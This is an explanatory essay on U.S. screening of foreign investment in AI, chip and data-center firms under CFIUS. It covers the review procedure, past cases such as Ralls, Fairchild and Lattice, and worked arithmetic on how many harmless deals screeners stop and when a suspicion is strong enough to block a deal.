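# Screening foreign investment in AI labs, chips and data centers: how many false positives are tolerable?

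## How investment screening works and what a false positive is

Investment screening is government review of foreign investments for national security risk. The government can impose conditions on a deal or block it. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) conducts the review. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security sit on it along with two White House offices. By May 2020, 77% of the 62 countries that the OECD had examined had at least some policy against security threats from foreign investment, according to *National Security Policies and Corporate Investment*.

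Governments are somewhat reluctant to screen foreign investment because they want the money. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Happens When Foreign Investment Becomes a Security Risk?* cites Commerce Department research that foreign investment supported about 16 million US jobs in 2019, roughly a tenth of the labor force. The United States also relies on foreign capital to make up for a shortage of domestic savings. Screening aims to keep nearly all of that capital and turn away the small part that poses a threat, but it is hard to tell the two apart.

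### The harms that governments fear

Owning part of a company can give an investor a board seat, a login, or a legal right to make decisions, all of which a spy would otherwise have to work to get. The statute behind CFIUS, the U.S. Code's *§ 4565. Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers*, defines control as the power to decide important matters, "whether exercised or not exercised". Because the concern is what an owner could do, even an investor with a spotless record can raise it.

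One fear is that a foreign owner will transfer a company's technology and know-how to its home country. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush ordered CATIC, a Chinese aerospace company, to give up MAMCO, a Seattle maker of aircraft parts. Officials worried that CATIC would gain technology that it would otherwise have needed an export license to get, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2018). A second fear is espionage through a company's data, its networks or its location beside a military base. A third is sabotage, since an owner could disrupt a power grid or secretly degrade a product that the armed forces use.

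Another risk is loss of supply. When a Japanese company set out in 1985 to buy a US firm that made special ball bearings for the military, the deal went through only after the buyer agreed to keep production in the United States. Leverage is harder to define. An investor who can withhold capital or veto a decision can pressure a company, and perhaps the government that depends on it. HDIAC (2021), a US defense information center, warned in a briefing that adversaries can use such a position to force technology transfers, infiltrate supply chains or reach sensitive data. Trump (2025), in *Memorandum on America First Investment Policy*, accused China and other adversaries of directing investment to gain "leverage in strategic industries".

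In July 2026 CFIUS published a matrix of the eight kinds of risk it encounters most often. It lists critical infrastructure, cybersecurity, information security, personal data, product integrity, proximity to sensitive sites, supply assurance and technology transfer, but has no separate row for leverage.

For each kind of risk, the committee has to assess threat, vulnerability and consequence, as defined in CFIUS's risk framework. Threat is a function of the foreign person's intent and capability to impair national security. Vulnerability is the extent to which the nature of the US business exposes national security to impairment. Consequence is the effect that could reasonably follow if the threat actor exploited the vulnerability. For example, a hostile buyer of a bakery chain is a threat with almost no vulnerability to exploit, while a missile-parts maker presents a vulnerability even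 if its buyer is friendly and poses almost no threat.

Officials can establish vulnerability fairly well because a company's products and customers are matters of record, but they have to infer the buyer's intent from indicators such as state ownership, home country, ties to third parties and past business in sanctioned countries. Most false positives and false negatives probably come from this inference.

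US law on foreign investment has expanded over fifty years as new fears have arisen. President Ford created CFIUS by executive order in 1975, when oil-exporting states were buying American securities. According to a Treasury memorandum, its purpose was to "dissuade Congress from enacting new restrictions", and it met only ten times in its first five years. In 1988, after the Japanese company Fujitsu bid for the chipmaker Fairchild, Congress gave the President power to block foreign takeovers. A 2007 law established the committee in statute, following an uproar over a Dubai state company's purchase of operations at six US ports. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 extended the committee's authority to some minority stakes and some purchases of land. In the America First Investment Policy of February 2025, a presidential memorandum rather than a statute, Trump promised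 a fast track for investors from allied countries, tighter restrictions on investors linked to China, and a continued welcome for passive stakes from anyone.

### One deal from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a private fund in Singapore wants to buy a 15% stake, with a board seat, in a California startup that designs networking chips for data centers.

The parties' lawyers first ask whether CFIUS has jurisdiction. The committee can review any deal that could give a foreign person control of a US business. The fund's 15 percent stake probably does not give it control. Since 2018, however, CFIUS can also review a covered investment, which is a minority stake that does not give control but does carry access to non-public technical information, board rights or a say in decisions at a sensitive business. A business is sensitive if it deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure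 or sensitive personal data. Critical technology mostly means items on specified US export control lists. If the startup's designs are on one of those lists, the board seat allows CFIUS to review the deal. Without the seat or any special access or say in decisions, the fund would be a passive investor and CFIUS probably could not review the deal.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2026), the parties must file when a foreign government acquires a substantial interest in a sensitive business, or when the business makes or designs critical technology subject to export licensing. The government can hold its interest indirectly. Under eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*, a single foreign state's substantial interest in the investor is enough, though the rule exempts a few allied states. If neither situation applies,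 the parties may close the deal without filing.

Many parties file anyway because clearance brings a safe harbor, which means that, with narrow exceptions, neither CFIUS nor the President will reopen the deal. Parties can file either a short declaration or a full notice, both described in CFIUS's annual report for 2025. The committee must respond to a declaration within 30 days. It can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, open a review on its own initiative, or tell the parties that it cannot reach a conclusion from the declaration alone. In that last case, the parties are free to close the deal but have no safe harbor.

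A notice, the long form of filing, starts a review of up to 45 days. Treasury runs the review with one other agency, and the Director of National Intelligence supplies a threat analysis. If concerns remain, the committee opens an investigation of up to 45 more days. It also investigates when a foreign government would control the business, or when the deal would put critical infrastructure under foreign control, unless it has already found no danger to national security. In extraordinary circumstances, it can extend the investigation by 15 days.

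If the agencies worry that the fund's director would see unreleased chip designs, they can propose mitigation, meaning binding conditions that let the deal proceed. The startup might have to keep its design files on a separate network, accept a government-approved security officer, and pay for outside audits, and these conditions can last for years. Under the committee's own standard, conditions must be "reasonably calculated to be effective", and officials must be able to verify compliance.

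If time runs out before the parties agree to terms, they can ask to withdraw the notice and refile it, which restarts the clock. This is now routine. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) reports that parties withdrew and refiled about a quarter of notices in 2025. Parties can also abandon the deal because they dislike the terms, the committee is about to send the case to the President, or the business reasons for the purchase no longer apply.

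Only the President can prohibit a deal, and he has 15 days to decide. He must find credible evidence that the foreign person might act in a way that threatens national security, and he must find that no other law adequately addresses the risk. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that courts cannot review the decision, although parties have challenged the fairness of the procedure in court. Presidents have issued 11 orders prohibiting deals.

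For the Singapore fund, a declaration followed by a notice, a full investigation, the extension and a presidential decision would add up to 150 days. That total excludes time spent on drafts, any refiling and any government shutdown. Lapses in federal funding paused the deadlines on cases filed in 2025 for more than 120 days in total.

### Deals that nobody filed

If the fund and the startup had closed without filing, CFIUS could still have reviewed the deal as a non-notified transaction. The regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, lets any member agency start a review within three years of closing if it has reason to believe that the deal falls within the committee's jurisdiction and may raise security concerns. After three years, only the chair can start a review, in consultation with the other members, and there is no final deadline. The committee can reopen a deal it has cleared only if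 a party gave false or misleading material information, omitted material information, or materially breached the conditions attached to the deal.

The U.S. president can order a foreign buyer to give up an acquisition long after the deal closes. In 2025 President Trump ordered the Chinese company Suirui to give up Jupiter Systems, an American maker of audiovisual equipment that it had bought in 2020. When Suirui failed to comply, the Justice Department sued. In January 2026 Trump ordered the Chinese-controlled company HieFo to give up chipmaking assets it had bought in 2024 from EMCORE, a New Jersey company.

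This power is the main reason a largely voluntary system gets any filings. It also means that a harmless owner who chose not to file can never be quite sure the matter is closed.

### Four ways a case can end

A foreign investment either would do harm if left alone or would not, and the government either stops it or allows it. ("Stops" here includes lesser burdens, which need separating below.)

| | Government stops or burdens the deal | Government allows the deal |
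|---|---|---|
| **Deal would do harm** | Correct intervention | False negative, or miss |
| **Deal would do no harm** | False positive | Correct clearance |

Misses include harmful deals that CFIUS never sees, those it examines and clears, and those that go ahead under conditions too weak to prevent the harm.

This table is hard to fill in for real deals. Once the government stops a deal, nobody can observe what the buyer would have done. A cleared deal may cause harm years later or in secret. The law also requires CFIUS to keep the parties' information confidential, usually including the fact that they filed. CFIUS told the public only that it could give no meaningful unclassified summary of the intelligence agencies' assessment of whether anyone is pursuing a coordinated strategy to acquire US critical technology companies.

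A false positive can result from a sound decision. Suppose that, given the evidence, a deal has a one in five chance of causing harm, and that this is above the action threshold, the probability above which stopping a deal leads to smaller losses on average than allowing it. The committee is then right to stop the deal, even though four out of five such deals would have been harmless.

The legal rules both encourage and limit caution. CFIUS does not clear a deal while any national security concern remains unresolved, which favors caution. Stephen Heifetz, a lawyer who practices before the committee, criticizes that caution in *CFIUS and the cost of risk aversion* (2024). He compares the committee to a doctor who will prescribe only medicine that creates no risk. Such a doctor never has to answer for a side effect, but many patients go untreated. The comparison leaves out that the committee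 needs credible evidence of a risk before it can impose conditions or send a case to the President.

### Grades of false positive

Screening can burden a harmless deal with anything from a lawyer's bill to a presidential order. In *CFIUS and the “America First” Investment Policy*, Heifetz and Grotto (2025) sort these burdens into three layers. Each year, parties to thousands of deals pay for legal assessment, parties to hundreds go through a filing, and parties to dozens face conditions, a block or a forced sale. The paper draws on consultations with dozens of lawyers, who know the burdens first-hand but mostly do not see the intelligence that might justify them. It puts no dollar figure on any layer. The layers are still a good starting point, and splitting them further gives six grades of burden.

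The mildest is legal analysis alone. The parties pay someone to work out whether the rules apply, conclude they need not file, and close the deal. Heifetz and Grotto think this may be the largest cost, because it falls on so many deals. Their best example is encryption. Because of a quirk in US export controls, a software product can count as an encryption item merely because it uses encryption provided by another company, such as Amazon Web Services, so nearly every software business that uses encryption has to check whether it deals in critical technology.

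Even when CFIUS clears a harmless deal, the parties that filed it pay fees and face a delay. That may be tolerable for a large company buying another, but a startup that needs the money to meet its payroll may not be able to wait five months.

A more serious false positive is imposing conditions on a deal that didn't need them. The deal closes, but the company has to keep paying to prevent something that was never going to happen. If the Singapore fund would never have looked at the design files, the separate network and the audits add no security.

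Abandoned deals leave a less clear record because no official makes a public finding. Fujitsu and Fairchild's French owner called off their sale in 1987, before any President had the power to block it. National Semiconductor bought Fairchild some months later at a discount, so the seller bore part of the cost. In the Dubai ports case, CFIUS and President George W. Bush had approved the purchase, but opposition in Congress drove the company to sell the port operations to an American buyer. A tally of the committee's decisions would still count that deal as a clearance.

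A block is the most visible grade, and it can be excessive even if the deal would have done harm without conditions. President Biden prohibited the Japanese company Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025. President Trump then reopened the review and let the deal proceed under a national security agreement that gives the US government certain rights in U.S. Steel. If that agreement removes the danger, the original block was stricter than necessary. This case is limited evidence, though, because Kirkland & Ellis stress that its path was unusual, with a public fight, a lawsuit and a change of administration.

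The last category is deals that nobody attempts. The fund reads the rules and invests in Taiwan instead, or it shrinks the deal. Heifetz and Grotto report that investors now commonly cap their minority stakes below 10% because that figure matters for jurisdiction. The startup then gets less money without any official knowing.

Deterring a deal is not always an error. Filings by Chinese investors fell by 43% in the two years after the 2018 law, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' account of CFIUS data. Some of the missing deals may have been ones Congress wanted to prevent, but the figure can't be used to tell how many.

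### Two meanings of "the false positive rate"

People who disagree about how often screening gets it wrong are often using different measures. In statistics, the false positive rate is the share of harmless deals that the government stops. Critics usually mean the share of stopped deals that were harmless, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. The two rates can differ widely.

Suppose screeners review 1,000 deals, 20 of which would do harm, a base rate of 2%. They stop 16 of the 20 harmful deals and 49 of the 980 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 5%. Even at that low rate, 49 of the 65 deals they stop, about 75%, are harmless. Defenders of the screening can cite the 5% and critics the 75%, and both figures are correct.

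If the same screeners, with the same skill, reviewed a riskier pool in which 200 of the 1,000 deals would do harm, they would stop 160 harmful deals and 40 harmless ones. The false positive rate would still be 5%, but the share of stopped deals that were harmless would drop to 20%. In general, if b is the base rate, h the share of harmful deals stopped and f the share of harmless deals stopped, the harmless share of all stopped deals is f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + hb]. When harmful deals are rare, the first term in the denominator is much larger than the second, so most stopped deals are harmless.

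The false positive rate depends as much on how heavy a burden must be to count as a false positive as on the formula used. Heifetz and Grotto estimate that more than 10,000 deals a year fall within CFIUS's jurisdiction, that it reviews 300 to 500, and that it conditions or seeks to block a few dozen. The rates here use round numbers of 10,000, 400 and 40, and assume the worst case for the committee, in which every deal was harmless. If a false positive means having to think about the rules, the rate is about 100%. If it means going through a review, the rate is 4%. If it means conditions or an attempted block, the rate is 0.4% of the deals within jurisdiction, or 10% of those reviewed. Under all three definitions, 100% of the flagged deals were harmless, because the calculation assumes that every deal was.

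Official counts can also mislead, to a lesser extent, because they count filings, so a deal that the parties withdraw and refile appears twice. Chinese investors filed more notices in 2025 than investors from any other country, but Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada each had more distinct deals.

None of these fractions counts the deals that nobody attempts, so a screening system can look better as it does more damage. Suppose the government would block ten of 100 harmless deals. If the parties to all 100 file, the measured false positive rate is 10%. If the parties to those ten expect to be blocked and give up before filing, the measured rate falls to zero, but the ten deals are still lost.

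## When a suspicion is strong enough to act on

CFIUS could learn a lot about the Singapore fund's stake in the chip startup without learning much about what the fund intends to do with it. The committee does not have to express its analysis of threat, vulnerability and consequence as a number, and no law sets the probability at which it should act on a suspicion. Simple arithmetic can at least show what the right probability depends on.

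### How reviewers judge a deal

The statute on GovInfo gives the Director of National Intelligence 30 days to deliver the threat analysis after the committee accepts a notice. The director must include the views of the relevant intelligence agencies and identify any known gaps in the intelligence they have collected. The director has no vote on the committee and no policy role, and the committee must keep the analysis independent. If the director has analyzed every foreign party to the deal within the past year, a summary of basic threat information can replace a new analysis.

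Finding nothing on the Singapore fund is good evidence that it is harmless if the agencies have watched it for years, but hardly evidence at all if no agency has ever had a reason to watch it.

Screening for the investor's own intent may also miss the threat, because a government can give orders to a company that means no harm. Moran (2009), in *Foreign Acquisitions and National Security*, recounts how Japan's trade ministry, under pressure from Socialist legislators, made the Japanese company Kyocera's American subsidiary withhold advanced ceramics from the Tomahawk cruise missile program. Kyocera came from an allied country and had no evident wish to harm the United States.

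Moran, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, is more interested in vulnerability and consequence, which outsiders can often judge from public facts. He argues that a foreign owner can do serious damage by cutting off supply only if a few producers dominate the industry, close substitutes are scarce and switching is expensive. It is not enough for the product to be important. Steel went into more than 4,000 kinds of US military equipment when the Russian company Evraz, whose controlling owner had close ties to the Kremlin, set out to buy Oregon Steel. But the top four exporting countries had no more than 40% of the world steel trade, and buyers could easily have gone elsewhere.

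He reaches the same conclusion about the Chinese oil company CNOOC's 2005 bid for Unocal, which caused an uproar in Congress. Unocal produced 70,000 barrels of oil a day in the United States, about 0.3% of what the country used. Even if CNOOC had shipped every barrel to China, which would have been slow and costly, American buyers could have replaced them with imports.

Moran judges the risk of technology transfer by how widely available the technology already is and how much difference it would make to whoever got it. He considers the worry about the Chinese company Lenovo's 2005 purchase of IBM's PC business far-fetched, because more than a dozen companies were competing for half of the personal computer market. There was more reason to worry about the French company Thomson-CSF's 1992 bid for the missile business of LTV, a US manufacturer. One LTV interceptor was at least a generation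 ahead of its rivals, and the French government owned 58% of Thomson-CSF, which had sold weapons or radar to Libya and Iraq.

These tests could spare many harmless deals, because a reviewer who finds that a hostile owner could do little damage doesn't need to decide whether the owner is hostile. They work less well for spying and sabotage, where even a small stake in an ordinary business might give someone the access they need. They also assume that a reviewer can count the substitutes, which is easy for steel but hard for a technology whose competitors may not exist yet.

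Roughly speaking, threat and vulnerability determine how likely harm is, and consequence determines how bad it would be.

### The legal standard and the courts

The statute and the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) require credible evidence both for a presidential block and for lesser steps such as conditions. For a block, that evidence must lead the President to believe that the investor "might take action that threatens to impair the national security".

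This standard concerns the quality of the evidence. The word "might" sets no minimum probability, so a solid report of a 2% chance of harm could arguably meet it. The statute also doesn't tell the President to weigh a deal's economic benefit. Its list of factors includes defense production, critical technology and American technological leadership in fields that affect security. The President could consider jobs and returns to investors only under a catch-all for other appropriate factors.

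Courts do not review whether the President got the answer right. The only ruling on a challenge to a presidential order against a foreign investment concerned wind farms. In March 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon. One site was in restricted Navy training airspace, and the other three were within seven miles of it. Ralls filed a notice only after the purchase, when CFIUS warned it that the Defense Department would otherwise start a review. In July CFIUS ordered construction to stop, and in September President Obama ordered Ralls to sell.

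Neither the committee nor the President ever told Ralls what the danger was. Ralls pointed out that other foreign owners had turbines in the area, and the government's lawyers conceded in court that some stood near the restricted airspace. The worry may have been about Ralls's owners in particular, so the other turbines don't show that the order was a false positive, and nobody can tell whether it was without access to the classified evidence.

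Ralls sued and won on procedural grounds. In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*, Judge Henderson (2014) wrote for the appeals court that the government had taken property worth $6 million without due process. The owner must get notice of the action, the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence. The government does not have to disclose classified evidence. The court applied a general test that weighs the private interest at stake, the government's interest, and both the "risk of an erroneous deprivation" and the value of extra safeguards. It did not review the President's finding of a threat, because doing so would require judges to decide questions of foreign policy and national security.

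The victory had a limited effect. Takiguchi (2026) reports in *Economic Security as National Security* that CFIUS now sends parties an unclassified summary of the risks, known as a Ralls letter, but typically only a few days before it acts. It is also unclear whether a buyer has the same rights before a deal closes, because the court relied on Ralls already owning the property. Ralls later settled and agreed to dispose of the wind farms.

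Takiguchi wants Congress to let courts overturn a decision in which the President exceeds or abuses his authority. He notes that courts already hear challenges to economic sanctions, though they defer heavily to the executive. Courts might then overturn an order that had no real evidence behind it. Review would probably not help much with an order based on a genuine but weak suspicion, because a deferential judge would still have to accept the officials' view of how much risk is too much.

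### The probability at which blocking pays

Suppose the government can only clear a deal or block it. Let p be the probability that the deal would do harm, H the net harm if it does, and B the benefit the country loses when the government blocks a harmless deal.

Clearing the deal leads to an average loss of pH. Blocking it leads to an average loss of (1 − p)B, because the block costs the country something only when the deal was harmless. Blocking is better when

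pH > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to p > B/(B + H).

The right-hand side is the action threshold. If the harm would be as large as the benefit, the threshold is 50%. If the harm would be 99 times as large, the threshold is 1%. Officials compare p with this threshold, and the strength of the evidence affects only p.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, 10 out of 1,000 deals would do harm. Reviewers flag 90% of the harmful deals and 5% of the harmless ones. On average, they flag 9 harmful deals and 49.5 harmless ones, or 58.5 in total, so a flagged deal has about a 15% chance of being harmful.

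Whether to block a flagged deal depends on H. If H is five times B, the threshold is 17%, and the government should clear the deal even though skilled reviewers found it suspicious, because only 15% of such deals are harmful. If H is 50 times B, the threshold falls to 2%, and the government should block all 58 flagged deals, even though about 49 of them would have been harmless.

Now suppose that only one deal in 1,000 would do harm. The same reviewers still flag about 50 harmless deals, but on average they catch only 0.9 harmful ones, so a flagged deal has a 1.8% chance of doing harm. That is just under the 2% threshold, so the government should clear the deal even if H is 50B.

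Blocking is better when the odds of harm, p/(1 − p), are greater than B/H. A flag is 18 times as common among harmful deals as among harmless ones (90% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds of harm by 18. If the starting odds are 1 to 999 and H is 50 times B, the evidence has to multiply the odds by about 20 to justify a block, so a flag alone is slightly too weak.

A second piece of evidence could make the suspicion strong enough to act on. If officials learned something about the fund that is three times as common among harmful investors as among harmless ones, and is unrelated to the original flag, the chance of harm would rise to about 5%. Real indicators are seldom so independent. A state-owned fund from a rival country may look suspicious because of its owner, its home country and its past partners, but all three could reflect the same underlying fact. A reviewer who counted each one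 separately would then be far too confident that the fund is harmful.

### Adding conditions

The committee can also approve a deal with conditions, which changes the result substantially. Suppose the conditions cost 0.1B, whether or not the deal is harmful, and remove 80% of the harm. The average loss is then 0.1B + 0.2pH. The table gives the average loss for each flagged deal under each choice, again with invented numbers.

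| Harmful deals per 1,000 | Chance of harm after a flag | Size of harm | Clear | Conditions | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.4% | 5B | 0.77B | **0.25B** | 0.85B |
| 10 | 15.4% | 50B | 7.69B | 1.64B | **0.85B** |
| 1 | 1.8% | 5B | **0.09B** | 0.12B | 0.98B |
| 1 | 1.8% | 50B | 0.88B | **0.28B** | 0.98B |

If ten in 1,000 deals are harmful, conditions are better than a block until H reaches about 24B. Above that, the 20% of the harm that conditions don't prevent outweighs the loss of the deal. If only one in 1,000 is harmful, the threshold rises to about 250B.

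When the government can impose conditions, it should block fewer harmless deals but burden more of them overall. If H is 5B and officials can only clear or block a deal, they should leave it alone unless the chance of harm exceeds 17%. If they can also impose conditions at a tenth of the cost, they should act once the chance exceeds 2.5%. A rise in the number of harmless deals under conditions could therefore be a sign of a sensible system.

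These results depend on the assumptions that conditions cost 0.1B and remove 80% of the harm. If they cost 0.3B and removed only 40%, the average loss in the table's top row would be 0.76B, about the same as clearing the deal. Officials who assume that conditions are cheap and effective will impose them on almost any deal.

### What the formula leaves out

Officials do not know H. They might think that a leaked chip design would most likely do modest harm but has a small chance of doing enormous harm. In that case, they can use the average harm in the formula. If there is a 90% chance that the harm is 5B and a 10% chance that it is 500B, the average is 54.5B and the threshold is under 2%. The 500B outcome contributes 50B of that average, even though officials consider it unlikely.

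This arithmetic is legitimate but easy to abuse. In the example with ten harmful deals, the roughly 940 deals that raised no flag each have about a 0.1% chance of doing harm. If somebody asserts that the harm would be 1,000B, the arithmetic favors blocking even those deals. Takiguchi warns that economic security claims rest on less imminent risks than threats such as terrorism, which makes them easier for a government to invoke. Moran's tests are a useful check because they require someone to explain how the harm would happen and why the country couldn't buy from another supplier.

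Some harms are also permanent. The government can order a foreign owner to sell a company, but the owner will still know any designs it has learned. Permanence is a reason to keep options open while more evidence comes in, but not a reason to increase H if H already includes the full long-run loss.

Officials can estimate the value of waiting for an investigation. In the top row of the table, imposing conditions is the best choice, with an average loss of 0.25B. If an investigation could show for certain whether the deal was harmful, officials could avoid that loss, so the investigation would be worth up to 0.25B. In the row below, it would be worth up to 0.85B. Real investigations are worth less because their findings are less certain.

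The safe harbor gives the committee another reason to hesitate before clearing a deal, because by clearing it the committee gives up the option to act on better information later. If the deal has not closed, waiting carries little danger because the investor has no access yet.

Waiting is not always the cautious choice, because a long investigation can harm the company. Heifetz's 2024 essay gives a hypothetical example, chosen to make his case, of a US startup that makes artificial intelligence software with possible military uses. The startup has no income and needs a European investor's money to pay its staff. The investor has also invested in China, and CFIUS worries about a small chance of Chinese influence. An outside monitor might settle the worry, but the startup can't afford one. If a long investigation causes the startup to fail, the loss is as great as if CFIUS had blocked the investment,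 and it is permanent.

The formula also assumes that investors don't change their behavior in response to screening. Heifetz (2023), in *The U.S. Government Should Try Harder to Minimize Costs*, argues that a foreign party willing to evade export controls is unlikely to file honestly with CFIUS. It might set up a fund in Britain or Canada to claim an exemption meant for allies, or break a promise not to look at the technology. Heifetz concludes that mandatory filing mostly burdens law-abiding investors. The think tank ITIF, in *Comments to the US Treasury Department Regarding the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), is also worried about Chinese investors disguising themselves, which it calls "false flagging", but it concludes that screening needs to be tougher.

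The arithmetic gives each of them some support. Suppose that disguise halves the share of harmful deals that reviewers flag, from 90% to 45%. With ten harmful deals per 1,000, the chance that a flagged deal is harmful drops from 15% to 8%, so honest investors make up a larger share of those flagged. The chance that an unflagged deal is harmful rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. If H is 50B, imposing conditions is better than clearing any deal with more than a 0.25% chance of harm, so officials would now have reason to burden all 1,000 deals. Better detection would be much less burdensome, if anyone can achieve it.

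The formula also omits deterrence, both of harmful investors and of harmless ones.

### Why officials lean toward caution

The arithmetic so far rests on the assumption that officials care about the country's losses in proportion to their size. But they have reason to care more about visible losses. A deal they cleared may bring hearings and headlines if it leads to a theft of military technology, while nobody will know if a startup they burdened would otherwise have become a great company.

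One official can be blamed for a committee's clearance long after it was given. *A Tale of Two Statutes* describes an October 2016 rally at which Donald Trump accused Hillary Clinton of giving Russia a fifth of American uranium. He was referring to a deal that came before CFIUS when Clinton, as Secretary of State, was one of the committee's several members. A candidate would be very unlikely to attack a rival over an investment that the committee had discouraged.

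Heifetz, who used to work on CFIUS, describes similar pressures inside the committee. Hundreds of people may contribute to its decisions, which officials present as those of the whole committee and do not have to defend in public. In his account, these people have every reason to treat a remote connection to China as decisive and no reason to weigh the long-term benefits of openness. He adds that under administrations from Reagan to Obama, a group within CFIUS would argue for letting low-risk deals through, and that this group has disappeared.

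The effect on the threshold can be large. An official might feel all of H but only a tenth of B, because the lost benefit falls on strangers. When H is 5B, this official's personal threshold is 0.1B/(0.1B + 5B), or about 2%, instead of 17%. That threshold would be right for the country if the harm were 50B. The official would block the flagged deals with a 15% chance of harm, perhaps in good faith, even though the country would be better off clearing them.

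Some of the imbalance comes from the statute. It requires senior officials to certify personally to Congress that a cleared deal meets the "no unresolved concerns" standard, but it doesn't require any official to certify what the country loses when a deal falls through. Any CFIUS member who thinks a deal doesn't meet the standard must also recommend action.

Heifetz's charge that the committee tolerates no risk is probably too strong. CFIUS cleared 67% of deals in 2025 within the first stage of review, not counting days when a funding lapse stopped the clock. If officials demanded zero risk, they probably couldn't clear so many so fast. The word "unresolved" leaves them room to decide that a remote possibility is not a concern. Heifetz also bases his account of the committee's incentives on experience rather than a count of decisions. The bias he describes is plausible and would matter most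 in borderline cases, but there is no good measure of its size.

His remedy is to let the committee approve a deal that is "in the national security interest" even if some concern remains. Officials could then consider that the AI startup might one day supply the military. Heifetz and Grotto propose barring the committee from offering conditions until deputy secretaries at the lead agencies agree that they are necessary and narrowly tailored. Senior officials would then have to answer for the burdens those conditions impose as well as for the deals they clear. Neither change would do much about blame, because an official who approved a risky deal for its benefits would still have to explain the decision if the deal went wrong, and would get little credit if it went well.

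## Should many deals be reviewed or few?

Reviewers can only suspect a deal they know about. As Heifetz and Grotto point out, CFIUS reviews only a small fraction of the deals within its reach, mostly ones that the parties chose to submit. People who favor broad review think the committee is missing too much and needs wider jurisdiction, more mandatory filing and better information about who owns what. Those who favor narrow review think the law already makes thousands of harmless investors consult lawyers, and that officials should concentrate on buyers they have reason to suspect.

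### The broad view

One argument for reviewing many deals is that a forced sale can't recover know-how a foreign owner has already gained. A review after closing may therefore come too late, which is a reason to make investors file before closing.

Another reason to review many deals is that investors can hide their ties to China. In the White House's *America First Investment Policy* (2025), Trump wrote that China pursues American technology in ways "both visible and concealed", often through partner companies or funds in third countries. If he is right, officials can't approve a fund without review just because it has an office in London or Singapore. The policy eases restrictions on investing in sensitive American businesses in proportion to an investor's "verifiable distance and independence" from the investment practices of China and other adversaries, and the investor has to prove both.

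The terms for investors with Chinese ties are much harsher. Trump directed agencies to use CFIUS and every other legal tool to restrict their investment in technology, critical infrastructure, health care, agriculture, energy, raw materials and other strategic sectors. These investors may buy critical businesses only where the purchase serves American interests. Trump promised to seek more authority over greenfield investment, in which a foreigner sets up a new business instead of buying one. He also promised to restrict adversaries' access to American talent and operations in sensitive technologies, "especially artificial intelligence". The listed adversaries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and the Maduro regime in Venezuela.

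A presidential memorandum can't do all of this, because agencies have to carry it out within existing law. A general power over greenfield projects would probably need an act of Congress. Even Chinese investors may still hold passive stakes. One of Trump's arguments is that China does not let American companies take over its critical infrastructure. That may be a fair complaint, but it has no bearing on whether a given Chinese investor would do harm.

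Swift and Soh (2026) make the fullest argument about disguise in *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews*. They work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, and were commenting on Treasury's plan for a Known Investor Program, which would speed up reviews for investors who submit information in advance. They see "corporate opacity", not slow approvals, as the fundamental problem. A foreign adversary can set up a US company in minutes without naming its owners, and people form more than 2 million US corporations and limited liability companies every year. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act to expose the owners of shell companies, but Swift and Soh report that Treasury's implementing rule exempts more than 99% of the companies Congress meant to cover.

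In 2015 the Chinese group Fosun bought Wright USA, the leading insurer of officials at the CIA, the FBI and other intelligence agencies. The purchase gave Fosun access to the names, job titles and personal information of tens of thousands of officials, some of them undercover. Nobody had filed the deal with CFIUS, which examined it only after it closed.

In 2016 Canyon Bridge, a fund based in Silicon Valley and registered in Delaware, offered $1.3 billion for the chipmaker Lattice Semiconductor. The money came from China's State Council, the government's top decision-making body. Canyon Bridge at first planned to rely on its American address to avoid a review. Lattice and legal counsel persuaded it to file for review, and Trump blocked the deal in 2017.

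The third example is a trailer park next to Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, home of the B-2 stealth bomber. A network of US shell companies owned the park, and a Canadian couple was behind the companies. Swift and Soh link the couple to Miles Guo, a self-described former affiliate of Chinese intelligence.

Wright USA is the clearest miss, but today's mandatory filing rules might not have caught it either. Insurance is not a critical technology, so the parties would have had to file only if a foreign government held a substantial interest in Fosun. Voluntary filing worked for Lattice, but it depended on a nervous seller. The trailer park is the weakest example. Swift and Soh write of "Chinese operatives", but their evidence is an association and a location, with no act of spying, so the purchase could just as well have been harmless.

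A state could also spread its money across many small stakes, and a committee that judges one deal at a time may find nothing alarming in any of them. Kilcrease (2023), in *The Role of Investment Security in Addressing China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, told a congressional advisory commission that Chinese venture investors joined 249 funding rounds for US startups in 2018, investing an estimated $3.2 billion. Between the 2018 law and April 2023, they took part in rounds worth over $2 billion for US AI companies. That total includes other investors' money, and Kilcrease could not tell from the data how sensitive the companies were. It is also hard to tell from these figures whether a state was coordinating the investments or each investor was simply seeking a good return.

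Kilcrease, who runs the economic security program at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, is more concerned about a gap in the law. Suppose a Chinese venture fund takes a small stake, with a board seat, in a promising AI startup. Unless the startup handles critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, CFIUS can review the deal only if export controls cover the startup's technology, and many emerging technologies are not covered.

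As a remedy, she proposes a new classification on the Commerce Department's export control list that would apply only to investment. Commerce could list an emerging technology there without restricting its export, and CFIUS could then treat it as critical technology. The classification would cover only investors from a few high-risk countries, such as those under a US arms embargo, and she wants officials to use it sparingly.

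She has good reason not to simply add AI models to the ordinary export control lists. Controls are impractical once a developer has put a model online for anyone to download. They also cannot prevent an owner from influencing a company from inside. A foreign investor might, for instance, make a startup less willing to follow voluntary safety standards without any technology crossing a border.

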